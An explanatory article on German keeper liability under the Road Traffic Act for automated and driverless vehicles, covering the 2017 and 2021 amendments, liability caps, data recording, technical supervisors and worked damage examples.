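# German keeper liability for automated and autonomous vehicles

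## Keeper liability and compulsory insurance before automated driving

Under German law, the keeper of a motor vehicle (*Halter*) is liable for deaths, injuries and property damage that the vehicle causes in operation, regardless of fault. The keeper must also carry liability insurance, and victims can claim directly from the insurer. The liability rule is in the Road Traffic Act (Straßenverkehrsgesetz, StVG), which goes back to a 1909 statute and developed around cars with human drivers. Parliament permitted automated driving in 2017 and driverless vehicles in 2021. Both times it kept the rule, with adjustments, and created no separate liability for artificial intelligence.

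### Strict liability and why it needs a statute

Under the general rule of German tort law, § 823 of the Civil Code, a person who unlawfully injures someone or damages their property owes compensation only if they acted intentionally or negligently, and the victim normally has to prove this fault. Strict liability (*Gefährdungshaftung*) requires no proof of fault. It applies to sources of danger that the law permits because they are useful, and it obliges the person in charge of such a source to pay for the harm that results from the danger.

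Because strict liability departs from the fault principle, German courts do not extend it by analogy to similar new dangers. Parliament has to name the danger in a statute, as it did for motor vehicles in the StVG. The reasoning is that strict liability can make people pay damages for lawful activities, so they should be able to read in advance which activities it covers.

Germany admitted e-scooters to its roads in June 2019. They are designed to go no faster than 20 km/h, and § 8 StVG exempts such slow vehicles from keeper liability. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Haftung bei Unfällen mit Elektrokleinstfahrzeugen im Straßenverkehr* (2026), the federal government's bill to end the exemption for scooters, describes the consequences for victims. The number of insured scooters rose from 180,000 in 2020 to 990,000 in 2023, and the number of third-party harm cases that insurers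 settled rose from 1,150 to 5,000. The insurance plate on a rented scooter identifies the keeper, usually the rental firm, but not the rider. A pedestrian who fell over a badly parked scooter had to prove the fault of a rider whom nobody could find, and even a known rider could reply that the wind or a passer-by had knocked it over. The scooters' compulsory insurance did not help a pedestrian who could not prove fault, because a liability insurer owes only what the insured person owes.

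In the bill, the government also gives two reasons for strict liability. The first is that rental firms draw most of the economic benefit from the scooters, so they should carry the matching risk. The second is that a strictly liable firm has to bear accident costs itself, and so will put more scooters on the street only where the extra benefit exceeds the extra cost of accidents and of avoiding them. Neither reason depends on who or what is steering. The government kept the old exemption for tractors and building machines because it saw no rise in accidents with tractors, and for motorised wheelchairs because disabled people need them to take part in social life.

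The Bundestag adopted the bill unchanged on 9 July 2026 as the *Gesetz zur Haftung bei Unfällen mit Elektrokleinstfahrzeugen im Straßenverkehr* (2026). The Bundesrat, the chamber of the federal states, approved it on 25 September (Hesse, 2026, *Bundesrat beschließt neue Haftungsregeln für E-Scooter*). The law takes effect on the first day of the quarter after promulgation, and the old rule still applies to earlier accidents.

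### What the keeper answers for

Under § 7(1), as published on Gesetze im Internet, the justice ministry's online collection of statutes, the keeper owes compensation for death, injury to body or health, and damage to property that occur "bei dem Betrieb eines Kraftfahrzeugs" (in the operation of a motor vehicle). The provision mentions neither a driver nor fault, which is the main reason it could still apply to vehicles without a driver.

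The keeper is the person who uses the vehicle on their own account and has the power of disposal that such use requires, according to a Federal Court of Justice judgment of 10 July 2007 on which the Bundesregierung relies. In practice, this is the person who bears the vehicle's costs, benefits from it and decides when and for what purpose it runs. The keeper is usually also the owner (Magnus, 2019, *Autonomously driving cars and the law in Germany*), but someone who leases a car for several years can be its keeper while the leasing company owns it. If the car is stolen, § 7(3) makes the thief liable instead of the keeper, unless the keeper's own fault made the theft possible, in which case both are liable. A keeper who lends the car to a friend stays liable for what the friend does with it.

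"Operation" is a broad term. German lawyers speak of *Betriebsgefahr*, the operational risk that a vehicle creates merely by being used in traffic. The harm must be an expression of that risk, according to *StVG-Schema*, a law-school outline of the claim (Bezzenberger, 2007). The keeper's liability is the same whether the driver misjudged a bend or the brakes failed.

§ 7 covers only harm to life, body, health and tangible property. It does not cover pure economic loss, which is financial loss that does not result from injury to the claimant or damage to the claimant's property. A haulier who misses a delivery because a crash has blocked the motorway therefore gets nothing under § 7. Financial loss that does result from injury or property damage is recoverable. An injured person can claim medical costs, lost earnings and compensation for pain, and close relatives of a person who died can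 claim for their grief. For a damaged car, a teaching outline from the Universität Augsburg lists the usual items as repair, loss of resale value, a hire car, the expert's report and the lawyer's fees.

The keeper's only real defence against a victim outside motor traffic, such as a pedestrian or a cyclist, is that force majeure (*höhere Gewalt*) caused the accident (section 7(2)). The courts read this narrowly. The event must come from outside the operation of the vehicle and must have been impossible to foresee or prevent. Magnus gives as examples a sudden lightning strike, an avalanche in a region that normally has none, and a stranger cutting the brake line. A storm that pushed a parked trailer into another vehicle did not qualify, partly because the media had warned of it the day before. A malfunction inside the vehicle never qualifies, however unforeseeable it was.

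That last point means that an error by an automated driving system is not force majeure, even under the unamended law. Diestel's Heidelberg doctoral thesis, *Die Haftung für Unfälle mit autonomen Fahrzeugen*, reaches the same result for vehicles that never need a driver, because a steering error by the system does not come from outside the vehicle. Hacking is less clear-cut. Diestel would treat an unavoidable attack during a journey as force majeure in principle, and an attack that gives the hacker control for a longer time as unauthorised use, like theft. In either case, the victim may have a claim only against a hacker whom nobody can identify.

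In return for this protection, § 12 StVG caps the keeper's liability for an ordinary vehicle at €5 million per accident for death and injury and €1 million for property damage. Since 2017 the caps have been higher for automated driving. If the claims of several victims together exceed the cap, each receives a proportionate share. The cap applies only to claims under the StVG, so a victim who can prove fault may still sue under the Civil Code without any upper limit.

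### Exclusions, the driver and collisions

Section 8 contains three exclusions from keeper liability. The first covers vehicles that cannot exceed 20 km/h, but Parliament has since made it inapplicable to driverless vehicles. The second excludes claims by anyone who was working in the operation of the vehicle when the accident happened, in practice mainly the driver. If a technical fault injures someone driving another person's car, the driver therefore has no claim against the keeper under § 7, but a passenger does. The third excludes damage to goods carried in the vehicle, except for what passengers wear or carry with them.

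The driver is also liable under § 18, for the same harm and within the same caps. The law presumes that the driver was at fault unless the driver proves otherwise. This is harsher than the Civil Code but is not strict liability. A victim who was partly to blame loses part of the claim against both the keeper and the driver.

Where several motor vehicles cause the damage, § 17 divides it between their keepers according to the circumstances, especially how far each vehicle caused the harm. If two similar cars collide at a junction and neither side can show that the other made a mistake, each car's operational risk counts equally against its keeper, so a keeper with €10,000 of damage recovers €5,000. If a heavy lorry collides with a small car, the lorry's keeper would bear more than half because the lorry poses the greater risk.

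Lawyers disagree about how an automated car should count in this sum. Magnus reports that another lawyer, Gail, proposes splitting such a collision 60 to 40 against the automated car because people expect safer driving from it. The automated car's keeper would then recover €4,000 in the example. Magnus sees little reason to assign a larger share of liability to automated cars in general when they cause fewer accidents, and would do so only where the particular car posed a greater danger in the particular situation. This approach fits § 17 better, since the section divides liability according to what caused the particular damage rather than the type of car involved.

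A keeper has a second defence against another keeper, but not against a pedestrian, that is easier to establish than force majeure. The keeper pays the other nothing if the accident was an unavoidable event (*unabwendbares Ereignis*), one that even an ideal driver who allows for others' mistakes could not have prevented. But § 17(3) excludes this defence if the accident resulted from a vehicle defect or equipment failure, so a keeper cannot rely on it if faulty software made the car brake for no reason.

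### Compulsory insurance and the direct claim

Strict liability does little for an injured person if the keeper cannot pay. The Compulsory Insurance Act (Pflichtversicherungsgesetz) therefore requires keepers to insure their vehicles, and the authorities do not allow a car on the road without proof of insurance. According to Magnus, the minimum cover in 2019 was €7.5 million for personal injury and €1.22 million for property damage, both above the ordinary caps in § 12. The policy covers both the keeper and the driver.

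Under § 115 of the Insurance Contract Act, the victim can sue the insurer directly. The insurer and the keeper are each liable for the whole sum, and the victim may choose whom to pursue. If the vehicle is uninsured or cannot be identified, the victim can claim from a compensation fund for traffic victims. With keeper liability and compulsory insurance combined, a solvent company pays a victim who shows that a particular vehicle in operation caused the harm. This explains why the German federal government calls keeper liability overwhelmingly important in practice.

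The manufacturer is also liable for a defective product, either without fault under the Product Liability Act or for fault under § 823 of the Civil Code. But the victim must prove the defect, and the manufacturer can argue that the car was sound when it went on sale or that the flaw was not yet scientifically detectable. Victims therefore turn to the keeper, and it is usually the keeper's insurer that later seeks recourse from the manufacturer.

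### The levels of automation and the study of 2012

In January 2012 the Federal Highway Research Institute (Bundesanstalt für Straßenwesen) published the work of a project group that had applied these rules to cars not yet on the market. *Rechtsfolgen zunehmender Fahrzeugautomatisierung* (Gasser, Arzt and colleagues, 2012) first defines degrees of automation by what the driver still has to do. With partial automation, the system steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch it the whole time. With high automation, the driver may look away but must take over within a certain time when the system prompts them. Full automation differs only in that the system can bring the car to a safe state by itself, normally by stopping, if the driver does not respond to the prompt.

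Section 1a StVG covers "highly or fully automated" driving functions and treats the two alike, because in both a driver remains in the vehicle and must be able to take over. Partial automation needed no new permission, since an attentive driver already satisfied the traffic rules. An "autonomous" driving function under § 1d needs no driver, but it may operate only in an approved operating area and with a remote technical supervisor. Diestel reserves "autonomous" for a vehicle that can make any journey on any road without human help (Level 5, the top of the industry's SAE scale), and no German statute regulates such a vehicle yet.

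At the time of the study, German traffic law did not allow a driver to look away at all, so the group had to assume that Parliament would permit it. *Legal consequences of an increase in vehicle automation*, the English version of the group's report, concluded that keeper liability would then apply at every level of automation without amendment. It reasoned that operational risk had always included technical defects as well as driving errors, and that a fault in an automatic control system is a technical defect. The keeper also still brings the vehicle into traffic, pays for it, profits from it and decides when it runs. Even when a system takes over because the driver has fainted and halts the car on a motorway lane, the group considered harm from the stationary car to be the keeper's risk.

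The group found insurance a more practical problem. At the time, insurers treated automated cars as special vehicles, which ordinary policies excluded or covered only for an extra premium. The group expected this to change once automated systems had type approval and the law allowed drivers to use them as intended.

The presumption that the driver was at fault was harder to justify. It still made sense for partial automation, because a driver who must watch the road and fails to correct the system has breached a duty. But according to Gasser and colleagues, a driver who is allowed to look away cannot be at fault during the automated phase unless they override the system or fail to take over on request. § 18 would still presume fault, and the driver would have to prove that the system was in control at the moment of the accident, which might be impossible.

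The study assesses the presumption in two slightly different ways. In the chapter on liability, the group called it "not always appropriate" but tolerable, since the motor policy covers the driver anyway and the driver benefits from the system. The German summary says more bluntly that the burden of proof no longer seems appropriate for high and full automation. The milder view holds for compensation, because the victim can claim from the keeper's insurer regardless of what the driver proves, but it is less reassuring for a driver facing claims above the insured sum.

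## The 2017 amendment for vehicles that still have a driver

Parliament later gave drivers the permission that the project group had to assume in its 2012 study. According to the reinsurer Gen Re, the Bundestag passed the amendment to the StVG on 30 March 2017 and the Bundesrat approved it on 12 May. A driver may now hand the car over to a highly or fully automated driving function and look away from the road. The keeper is still liable without fault under § 7 and the driver for presumed fault under § 18, but the driver can now rebut that presumption more easily. If the automated function caused the harm, victims can claim up to twice as much without proving fault.

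Parliament acted before any such car was on sale. Gen Re notes that the UN regulation on steering then allowed continuous automatic steering only up to 12 km/h. The Bundestag's *Entwurf eines ... Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes* (2017), which contains the Bundesrat's comments on the bill and the government's reply, gives the government's reasons for not waiting. The government said that manufacturers needed to know the minimum requirements before investing, and that drivers needed to know they still had to watch the road when using the partially automated systems already on sale, which some advertising oversold. It left driverless vehicles for later, and an editorial, *Hochautomatisierung jetzt, Vollautonomisierung später?* (2017), described the act as settling only an intermediate step.

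### What the system must be able to do

Section 1a permits a driver to use a highly or fully automated driving function if they use it as intended. Once switched on, the function must be able to steer, accelerate and brake, and to follow the traffic rules that apply to drivers. The driver must be able to override it or switch it off at any time. It must detect when the driver needs to take over and signal this early enough, and it must alert the driver to any use that conflicts with the manufacturer's description of the system. The manufacturer must declare in that description that the car meets these requirements. The function also needs approval under international or EU technical rules. A system that falls short may still be legal as driver assistance, but the driver still has to watch the road.

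"Intended use" (*bestimmungsgemäße Verwendung*) depends mainly on the manufacturer's description. If the manufacturer designed a function for motorways, a driver who switches it on in a town is not using it as intended. The Bundesrat objected that this would let manufacturers define a term on which liability depends, and it asked for a definition in the statute. The government refused because systems differ between manufacturers. It did not expect manufacturers to describe their systems more narrowly than the law required, because they would lose sales.

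ADAC, Germany's largest motoring club, said in a written statement that manuals defined intended use very narrowly while the technology allowed drivers to do much more. It added that experience with Tesla's Autopilot suggested this gap led many drivers into misuse. The statement is in the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 101. Sitzung* (2017), the transcript of the transport committee's expert hearing on 20 March 2017. ADAC wanted cars to make unintended use technically impossible. Parliament required only a warning, so a driver can still switch on a motorway function in the wrong place and be at fault for the result.

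### What the driver may do and must notice

The bill listed only the driver's duties. The Bundesrat, ADAC and consumer advocates all asked what a driver could do while the system was in control, and Parliament added a rule on this. Under § 1b, the driver may turn away from the traffic and from controlling the vehicle, but must stay alert enough to take over at any time. The driver must take over without delay if the system prompts them to, or if they notice, or should notice from obvious circumstances, that the conditions for intended use no longer exist.

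There was disagreement over how much warning the system should have to give. The Bundesrat wanted at least a human reaction time of 1.5 to 2 seconds plus a safety margin. The consumer federation vzbv, in *Rechtssicher fahren mit automatisierten Fahrzeugen* (2017), proposed that 40 seconds should always count as enough, with shorter periods possible in places such as car parks. At 120 km/h a car travels about 1.3 kilometres in 40 seconds, so the system would have to predict that far ahead that it was going to reach its limits. Jürgen Bönninger, a vehicle engineer who testified at the hearing, advised against any fixed number because one manoeuvre might need 4 seconds and another 28. The government offered to replace "timely" in the bill with "sufficient time reserve", and Parliament adopted the change. The new wording rules out a handover at the last moment but leaves the number of seconds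 to technical rules and the courts.

The phrase "obvious circumstances" caused more trouble. Kirsten Lühmann, a Social Democratic member of the committee, asked how drivers could notice anything obvious if they did not have to pay basic attention. The Bundesrat had considered what would be obvious at three levels of attention. A driver who must watch the road constantly should notice that the system has missed a speed limit sign. If the driver must watch only some of the time, sudden snowfall would be obvious but the missed sign would not. A driver who may turn away completely need only notice when every warning light in the car is flashing. Parliament allowed drivers to turn away, so they do not have to watch constantly, but that permission does not settle whether a driver reading e-mails has to notice the snow.

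Eric Hilgendorf, a law professor in Würzburg, told the committee that courts would normally ask what a careful driver would have noticed, but that this test did not help because nobody yet knew how a careful driver behaves in a car that drives itself. He recommended giving examples in the explanatory notes and leaving the rest to case law. Volker Lüdemann, a professor of business law in Osnabrück, expected the case law to take years to develop. Until then, he wrote, drivers could avoid an accusation of negligence only by driving themselves.

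The VDA, the car manufacturers' association, expected the first systems to be unable to detect a siren or reliably interpret a police officer's hand signals, and asked Parliament to let manufacturers leave both to the driver. Section 1a contains no such provision. If an automated car blocks an ambulance, the driver's fault therefore depends on whether the siren was an obvious circumstance and whether the manufacturer had explained the limitation.

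### How recorded data help to rebut the presumption of fault

Under § 1a, the person who switches on the function and uses it is still legally the driver, even while not steering. Section 18 therefore still presumes that this person was at fault. But the driver can now rely on § 1b to show that looking away was permitted. The driver was not negligent if the system was in control, issued no prompt to take over and gave no obvious sign that its limits had been reached.

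The 2012 study warned that drivers might be unable to prove that the system was in control. To address this problem, Section 63a requires the car to record the time and its position whenever control passes between driver and system, the system asks the driver to take over, or a technical fault occurs in the system.

Suppose an automated car hits the back of a van at 14:32. If the data show that the driver switched on the function at 14:05 and that no takeover request or fault followed, the driver has most of the evidence needed to rebut the presumption. If the system issued a takeover request 20 seconds before the collision and the driver did nothing, the same data support a claim for negligence. If the driver took back control at 14:30, it is an ordinary case of human driving. The keeper owes compensation under § 7 in all three cases.

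vzbv welcomed the recording because it allows drivers to prove their innocence, while ADAC considered it essential for victims who need to prove a driver's fault. The data do not settle every dispute, however. They do not show whether it was snowing or whether the driver was asleep. The Bundesrat also wanted the car to record why the system had asked the driver to take over, since an unreadable traffic sign is less urgent than an imminent collision. The government refused in order to keep data collection to a minimum, and said that it did not want to introduce general accident recording.

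The experts also disagreed about how long to keep the data. vzbv wanted the car to overwrite them continuously and save only the last ten seconds before an accident. ADAC replied that speeding drivers could then blame the system once the evidence had been overwritten. Parliament set a period of six months, or three years if the car was involved in an accident. It also required the keeper to have the data passed to anyone who needs them to pursue or defend a claim arising from the accident, which gives the victim a right to evidence that may be in the other side's car.

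### Whether the manufacturer should be strictly liable

The Bundesrat's main objection to the bill was that it did nothing about the manufacturer's liability. As cars handle more driving situations themselves, the driver contributes less, but the keeper would still be liable and pay the insurance premiums. The Bundesrat recommended extending strict liability to the manufacturer in proportion to the degree of automation, and asked the government to work out how. It argued that consumers would find it hard to prove which technical fault had made the manufacturer liable. It also thought manufacturers would take more care if they had to weigh their profits against the cost of accidents.

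In the Bundestag paper, the government briefly rejected this. It considered the general liability rules sufficient and pointed out that product safety and product liability rules, shaped by EU law, already existed. The second point is stronger, because an EU directive had already harmonised strict liability for defective products and limited what member states could add. But the directive does not clearly exclude liability based on operating a vehicle, such as that under § 7, which does not depend on a defect.

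At the hearing, Lüdemann criticised the bill for following the principle "das Auto lenkt, der Fahrer haftet" (the car steers, the driver is liable). He wanted the driver or keeper to be liable while a human was driving, and the manufacturer while the system was driving. The phrase conflates the driver's liability with the keeper's. The driver is liable only for fault, which § 1b makes less likely. The keeper is liable regardless of fault, and compulsory insurance covers that liability. Hilgendorf defended the bill by telling the committee that it left the existing division of responsibility intact and that this system had proved itself largely because of the insurance.

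vzbv agreed with Lüdemann that the manufacturer should pay, and wanted victims to be able to sue it first, without proving fault. The Product Liability Act was not enough in its view because of the exceptions for manufacturers, such as the one for undetectable defects. In such a case the keeper would be liable for a flaw that the keeper could not influence at all. The federation also used the economic argument that the government later made about scooter rental firms: a strictly liable manufacturer has to count even the accidents that happen despite proper care.

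In an ADAC survey of 1,043 members in October 2016, half thought the manufacturer should be liable for an accident caused by an autonomous vehicle, 18% chose the user and 9% the keeper. The question was about vehicles that drive without any human intervention, which the bill did not cover.

The proposals would have affected victims differently. Under Lüdemann's division, a pedestrian would have had to find out who had been driving before knowing whom to sue. vzbv thought the recorded data would show this quickly, but the pedestrian would still have had to obtain them. The Bundesrat's version would have kept the keeper strictly liable and made the manufacturer strictly liable too, so it could not have left victims worse off. It would mainly have changed who bore the cost in the end. Parliament adopted neither proposal and, as Gen Re reports, kept the existing system and changed only the liability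 caps.

Section 1c required the transport ministry to evaluate the new rules scientifically after the end of 2019. The bill had limited the evaluation to §§ 1a and 1b, while the Bundesrat wanted it to cover the whole act, including the effects on insurance contracts. Gen Re thought that liability might come up again at that point, but who is liable did not change. When Parliament next revised the rules, for driverless vehicles in 2021, it again made the keeper liable.

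### Why Parliament doubled the caps

When the use of a highly or fully automated driving function causes the damage, § 12 now caps liability at €10 million per accident for death and injury, instead of €5 million, and at €2 million for property damage, instead of €1 million.

The Bundesrat wanted to delete the higher liability cap for automated driving from the bill. It argued that a victim's injuries are the same whether a drunk driver or a faulty system caused them, so the cap should be the same too. It also expected insurers to raise cover and premiums. The consumer federation vzbv saw a contradiction in the bill, because the government promised that automated driving would make roads safer but doubled the sum for which keepers were liable. It pointed out that aviation law sets no higher caps for aircraft with autopilots.

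The government replied only that victims needed the protection. ADAC explained why. When a human causes an accident, the victim can often prove negligence and claim the full loss under the Civil Code, which has no cap. When the system is driving, there is often no negligent driver, so the victim has to rely on strict liability, which is capped. The higher cap partly makes up for the lack of an uncapped claim. On this view, the higher cap does not imply that automated cars are more dangerous, which answers vzbv's objection. ADAC saw no reason for premiums to rise.

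Bönninger went further and proposed having no cap until there was enough data to set one. The government had admitted that it chose the new figures without any experience to base them on, and he considered them arbitrary. The StVG already exempts armoured tracked vehicles from the cap, and his draft added automated driving functions to that exemption.

### An accident with €8.5 million of damage

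Suppose a car leaves the road, injures several pedestrians and destroys part of a shop. The injuries amount to €7 million and the property damage to €1.5 million. Nobody else is to blame.

| | Damage | Recoverable under the StVG if the system caused the accident | Recoverable under the StVG if a human was driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury | €7 million | €7 million | €5 million |
| Property | €1.5 million | €1.5 million | €1 million |
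| Total | €8.5 million | €8.5 million | €6 million |

If the automated function was driving and wrongly steered the car off the road, the higher caps apply. Both sums are below them, so the victims recover everything from the keeper's side without proving fault or a product defect.

If a human was driving, the ordinary caps apply and leave €2.5 million of the losses uncovered. The injured pedestrians share €5 million in proportion to their losses, so one with €3.5 million of damage receives €2.5 million under the StVG. The shop's owner receives two thirds of their loss. To recover the rest, the victims have to prove under § 823 of the Civil Code that the driver acted negligently or intentionally. They cannot use the presumption of fault in § 18 for this part, because claims under § 18 are subject to the same caps.

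Negligence is easy to prove if the driver was looking at a phone. But a driver who faints without any warning is not negligent, so the victims can recover at most €6 million. That is half the cap that applies after a system error, although no one is at fault in either case. The Bundesrat's complaint about inconsistency is strongest here.

For the higher caps to apply, the use of the function must also have caused the damage. Proof that it was switched on is not enough. If a tyre bursts while the system is driving and no driver, human or automated, could have kept the car on the road, the keeper's insurer can argue that the tyre caused the accident and that the ordinary caps apply. In the example, €2.5 million would depend on that argument. The victims would probably have to prove the causal link, since they are relying on the higher cap. The data recorded under § 63a show whether the driver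 or the system was in control, but not why the car left the road, so the victims may also need an expert.

A higher cap also helps only if someone can pay. Magnus gives the minimum cover for 2019 as €7.5 million for injury and €1.22 million for property. With that cover, the insurer would pay for all the injuries, but the keeper would personally owe the remaining €280,000 of the property damage. A policy with higher cover avoids this.

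If the injuries amounted to €12 million, even the higher cap would not cover them. Victims could recover €10 million from the keeper's insurer and sue the manufacturer for the remaining €2 million, but they would have to prove a defect. § 16 StVG preserves claims against other responsible parties, so victims directed to the keeper can still use the Product Liability Act, which at the time capped the manufacturer's liability for injuries at €85 million. vzbv had feared they would lose access to it.

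### When the system injures its own driver

All these rules protect other people better than the person in the driver's seat. Suppose the system steers a borrowed car into a bridge pillar, and the driver and a passenger each suffer €200,000 of harm. The passenger can claim the whole sum from the keeper's insurer. The driver probably gets nothing under § 7, because § 8 excludes people working in the operation of the vehicle.

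The exclusion for people involved in operating the car seems to apply even to a driver who is lawfully reading e-mails. § 1a treats the person who activates and uses the automated driving function as the driver, and § 1b requires that person to stay ready to take over. One could still argue that such a driver is no more involved in operating the car than a passenger. If the driver is also the keeper, as in most private cars, the claim fails anyway, because keepers cannot owe compensation to themselves.

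If another vehicle was involved, the driver may have a claim against its keeper. After a single-car accident, the main remaining option is a claim against the manufacturer, which requires proof that the system was defective. The Bundesrat's proposal to extend strict liability to manufacturers would not have closed this gap if Parliament had kept the exclusions in § 8, because the driver would still have had no strict liability claim against the manufacturer under the StVG.

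## The 2021 act on driverless vehicles and the changes since

The act on autonomous driving (*Gesetz zum autonomen Fahren*) took effect on 28 July 2021 and permits vehicles that nobody drives. It added §§ 1d to 1l to the StVG. Everyone on board is a passenger, so an injured occupant can normally claim from the keeper's insurer, whereas the driver of an automated car cannot. The keeper is still strictly liable under § 7, but § 18, which presumes that the driver was at fault, does not apply because there is no driver. A technical supervisor remotely performs a few of the driver's tasks and is liable only for fault.

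### What a vehicle needs before it may operate

The government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (Bundesregierung, 2021), covers vehicles that can handle the whole driving task within a defined area (SAE Level 4). The government mainly had in mind small shuttle buses and delivery vehicles, though an ordinary car with extra equipment also qualifies. It did not expect private individuals to become keepers of such vehicles in the foreseeable future.

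Section 1e requires the vehicle to have the prescribed technical equipment, an operating permit from the Federal Motor Transport Authority (Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt, KBA), an approved operating area and an ordinary registration.

The equipment must be able to drive without constant supervision and comply with the traffic rules that apply to drivers. It must detect when it reaches its limits, keep a protected radio link to the supervisor and allow the supervisor to deactivate it at any time. It must also be designed to avoid accidents. If some harm is unavoidable, it must put human life before property, and it may not weigh one life against another by characteristics such as age or sex.

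The keeper proposes the operating area and the competent authority approves it. If a vehicle cannot follow the rules at a particular spot, such as a level crossing without barriers, that spot must be excluded from its area, but the vehicle may still operate elsewhere. The Bundesregierung's *Stellungnahme des Bundesrates und Gegenäußerung der Bundesregierung* (2021) contains the Bundesrat's request that the act expressly mention sirens and police hand signals. Parliament left this to the general duty to follow traffic rules. In 2017 the car industry had wanted to leave responding to sirens to the driver, but a driverless vehicle has to respond to them itself.

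The KBA could not yet test every requirement because the international standards were unfinished. For a transitional period, the Bundesregierung was willing to accept the manufacturer's binding declaration on the requirements the KBA could not test. The national permit is valid only in Germany. EU approval rules assumed a driver, and the government thought that under those rules a shuttle without a driver's seat was closer to a robot than to a motor vehicle. For liability, however, the shuttle is a motor vehicle and § 7 applies.

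A 2022 implementing ordinance, the AFGBV (*Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung*), sets out the details. Section 1j authorises it to regulate technical tests, the suitability of operating areas and the supervisor's qualifications, among other things. Section 1k allows the armed forces, police, fire brigades and similar services to depart from the technical and operating rules where their public tasks require it.

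### The minimal-risk condition

A driverless vehicle that cannot handle a situation must be able to put itself into what § 1d calls a minimal-risk condition (*risikominimaler Zustand*). The government's bill defined this only as a state of the greatest possible road safety. In the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Verkehr und digitale Infrastruktur* (2021), the transport committee specified that the vehicle stops in the safest possible place and switches on its hazard lights. The committee also added the occupants to the people whose safety counts.

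The vehicle must do this in several situations:

- it could continue only by breaking a traffic rule;
- it reaches the limits of its abilities or of its operating area, or a technical fault impairs its driving;
- the supervisor prescribes a manoeuvre that would endanger someone;
- the supervisor or, since the committee's changes, an occupant deactivates it;
- the radio link fails or someone gains unauthorised access to it.

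According to the German federal government, the vehicle should react in proportion to the fault and the traffic, which does not always mean braking hard, and should normally stop at the next opportunity. A stationary vehicle can still be dangerous. If a shuttle loses its radio link and stops just behind a bend, and a cyclist rides into it, the keeper is probably liable under § 7. The 2012 project group reached the same result for a car that an automated system had stopped on a motorway.

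### The duties of keeper, supervisor and manufacturer

Section 1f gives the keeper of a driverless vehicle more duties than an ordinary keeper has. The keeper must have the driving systems maintained regularly and make sure that someone performs the supervisor's tasks. The keeper must also take precautions to ensure that people follow traffic rules unrelated to steering, such as those on seat belts, tyres and loads. In an ordinary vehicle, much of this falls to the driver. A keeper who negligently skips maintenance may therefore face uncapped fault liability under the Civil Code as well as liability under § 7.

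The technical supervisor must be a natural person. The federal government ruled out institutions because it feared that their internal organisation would interfere with the supervisor's duties. One person may supervise several vehicles and need not watch any of them constantly. The supervisor has to respond when a vehicle signals a problem, deactivate it when necessary, and contact the occupants after it has stopped in a minimal-risk condition. This role also made the act compatible with the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which in the government's reading permits driverless vehicles if a person inside or outside can deactivate them.

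If a traffic light is stuck on red, the vehicle stops and proposes to continue. The supervisor checks the data and releases the manoeuvre, which the vehicle then carries out itself. The Bundesrat objected that the bill seemed to oblige the supervisor to release some movement even when standing still was the only safe choice. The committee changed the wording, so the supervisor must now assess the proposal and may release it only if it does not endanger traffic. The insurers' association GDV points out that the StVG does not provide for supervisors to carry out manoeuvres themselves, and that their decision-making power is not clearly defined.

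The manufacturer must assess the vehicle's risks and demonstrate its protection against hacking for as long as the vehicle is in use. It must also supply an operating manual, offer training, and report any tampering it discovers. It owes these duties to the authorities and the operator, and the act did not make it strictly liable to accident victims.

### Data, testing and evaluation

Section 63a requires automated cars to record little more than who was in control and when, whereas section 1g obliges the keeper of a driverless vehicle to store 13 kinds of data, including speed, acceleration, weather, software version, the condition of safety systems and commands received from outside. The keeper must store them when the supervisor intervenes, an accident or near-accident happens, the vehicle unexpectedly changes lane or swerves, or its operation is disrupted. These records can show whether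 it was snowing or whether someone sent the vehicle an unauthorised command.

The bill had designed the data storage rules mainly for the authorities. The Bundestag committee added a right to the data for anyone who needs it to pursue or defend a claim after an accident involving the vehicle. It also required manufacturers to make storage technically possible, a duty the Bundesrat had found missing from the bill.

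Victims still have no right under § 1g to get the supervisor's name from the keeper. The Bundesrat expected keepers to hire service companies with many employees, which would make it hard for a victim to find out who was supervising at the time. It proposed adding the supervisor's name to the data that the keeper must store. The committee left the list of data unchanged, and the victim's right of access covers only the data on that list. The KBA, however, may ask the keeper for the name.

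Sections 1h and 1i deal with systems that are not yet in regular use. A manufacturer may sell a car with a dormant driving function if the function cannot affect the approved systems while it is off, but activating it later needs KBA approval. Test vehicles need a KBA permit but no approved operating area, and a driver or an on-site supervisor must watch them constantly.

Section 1l required the transport ministry to evaluate the act after the end of 2023, with a possible second evaluation by 2030 if there was too little experience to judge. The section specifically mentions the development of autonomous driving, data protection and the findings from tests, but not liability. Experience accumulated slowly. The Deutscher Verkehrsgerichtstag's *KI-Haftung im Straßenverkehr/ Haftung beim autonomen Fahren*, a set of papers for the January 2023 traffic law congress in Goslar, still described fully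 autonomous driving as coming to German roads in the foreseeable future.

### Who pays when nobody drives

For example, a shuttle stops behind a broken-down lorry and proposes to pass it across a solid line. The supervisor approves the manoeuvre although the camera image shows an approaching cyclist, and the shuttle hits the cyclist, causing €300,000 of harm. The cyclist can claim the whole sum from the keeper's insurer under § 7, regardless of whether the supervisor was careless or the software should have rejected the manoeuvre.

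Fault matters once the damage exceeds the cap. Parliament extended the higher caps of 2017 to driverless vehicles but did not raise them again, because the Bundesregierung saw no reason to expect more damage than from automated cars with a driver. If the shuttle injures several people and the damage comes to €12 million, they can recover €10 million under the StVG. To recover the other €2 million, they have to prove that someone was at fault, for example the supervisor under § 823 of the Civil Code. The keeper's compulsory insurance must also cover the supervisor, so victims do not depend only on the supervisor's own money, but the policy may not be large enough to pay everything.

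In the bill, the government said that a keeper who delegates the supervisor's task is normally also liable for the supervisor's mistakes. GDV considers this unsettled. Under § 831 of the Civil Code, an employer can escape liability for an employee's wrongful act by proving careful selection and supervision, and GDV asks whether a keeper could similarly rely on having chosen the supervisor properly. The committee's amendment may have helped the keeper slightly, because the bill had required the keeper to perform the supervisor's tasks, while the final version only requires the keeper to ensure that someone performs them. On the other hand, "ensure" (*gewährleisten*) is a strong word, and letting keepers escape liability so easily would give them a reason to outsource the work.

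Victims can claim up to the higher liability caps more easily when the vehicle is driverless than when it is an automated car. For automated cars, the higher caps apply only if the use of the function caused the damage, so an insurer can argue that a burst tyre was the cause and that the lower caps apply. For driverless vehicles, § 12 refers to damage in the operation (*beim Betrieb*) of the autonomous function. This resembles the broad wording of § 7 and seems to cover damage from a burst tyre.

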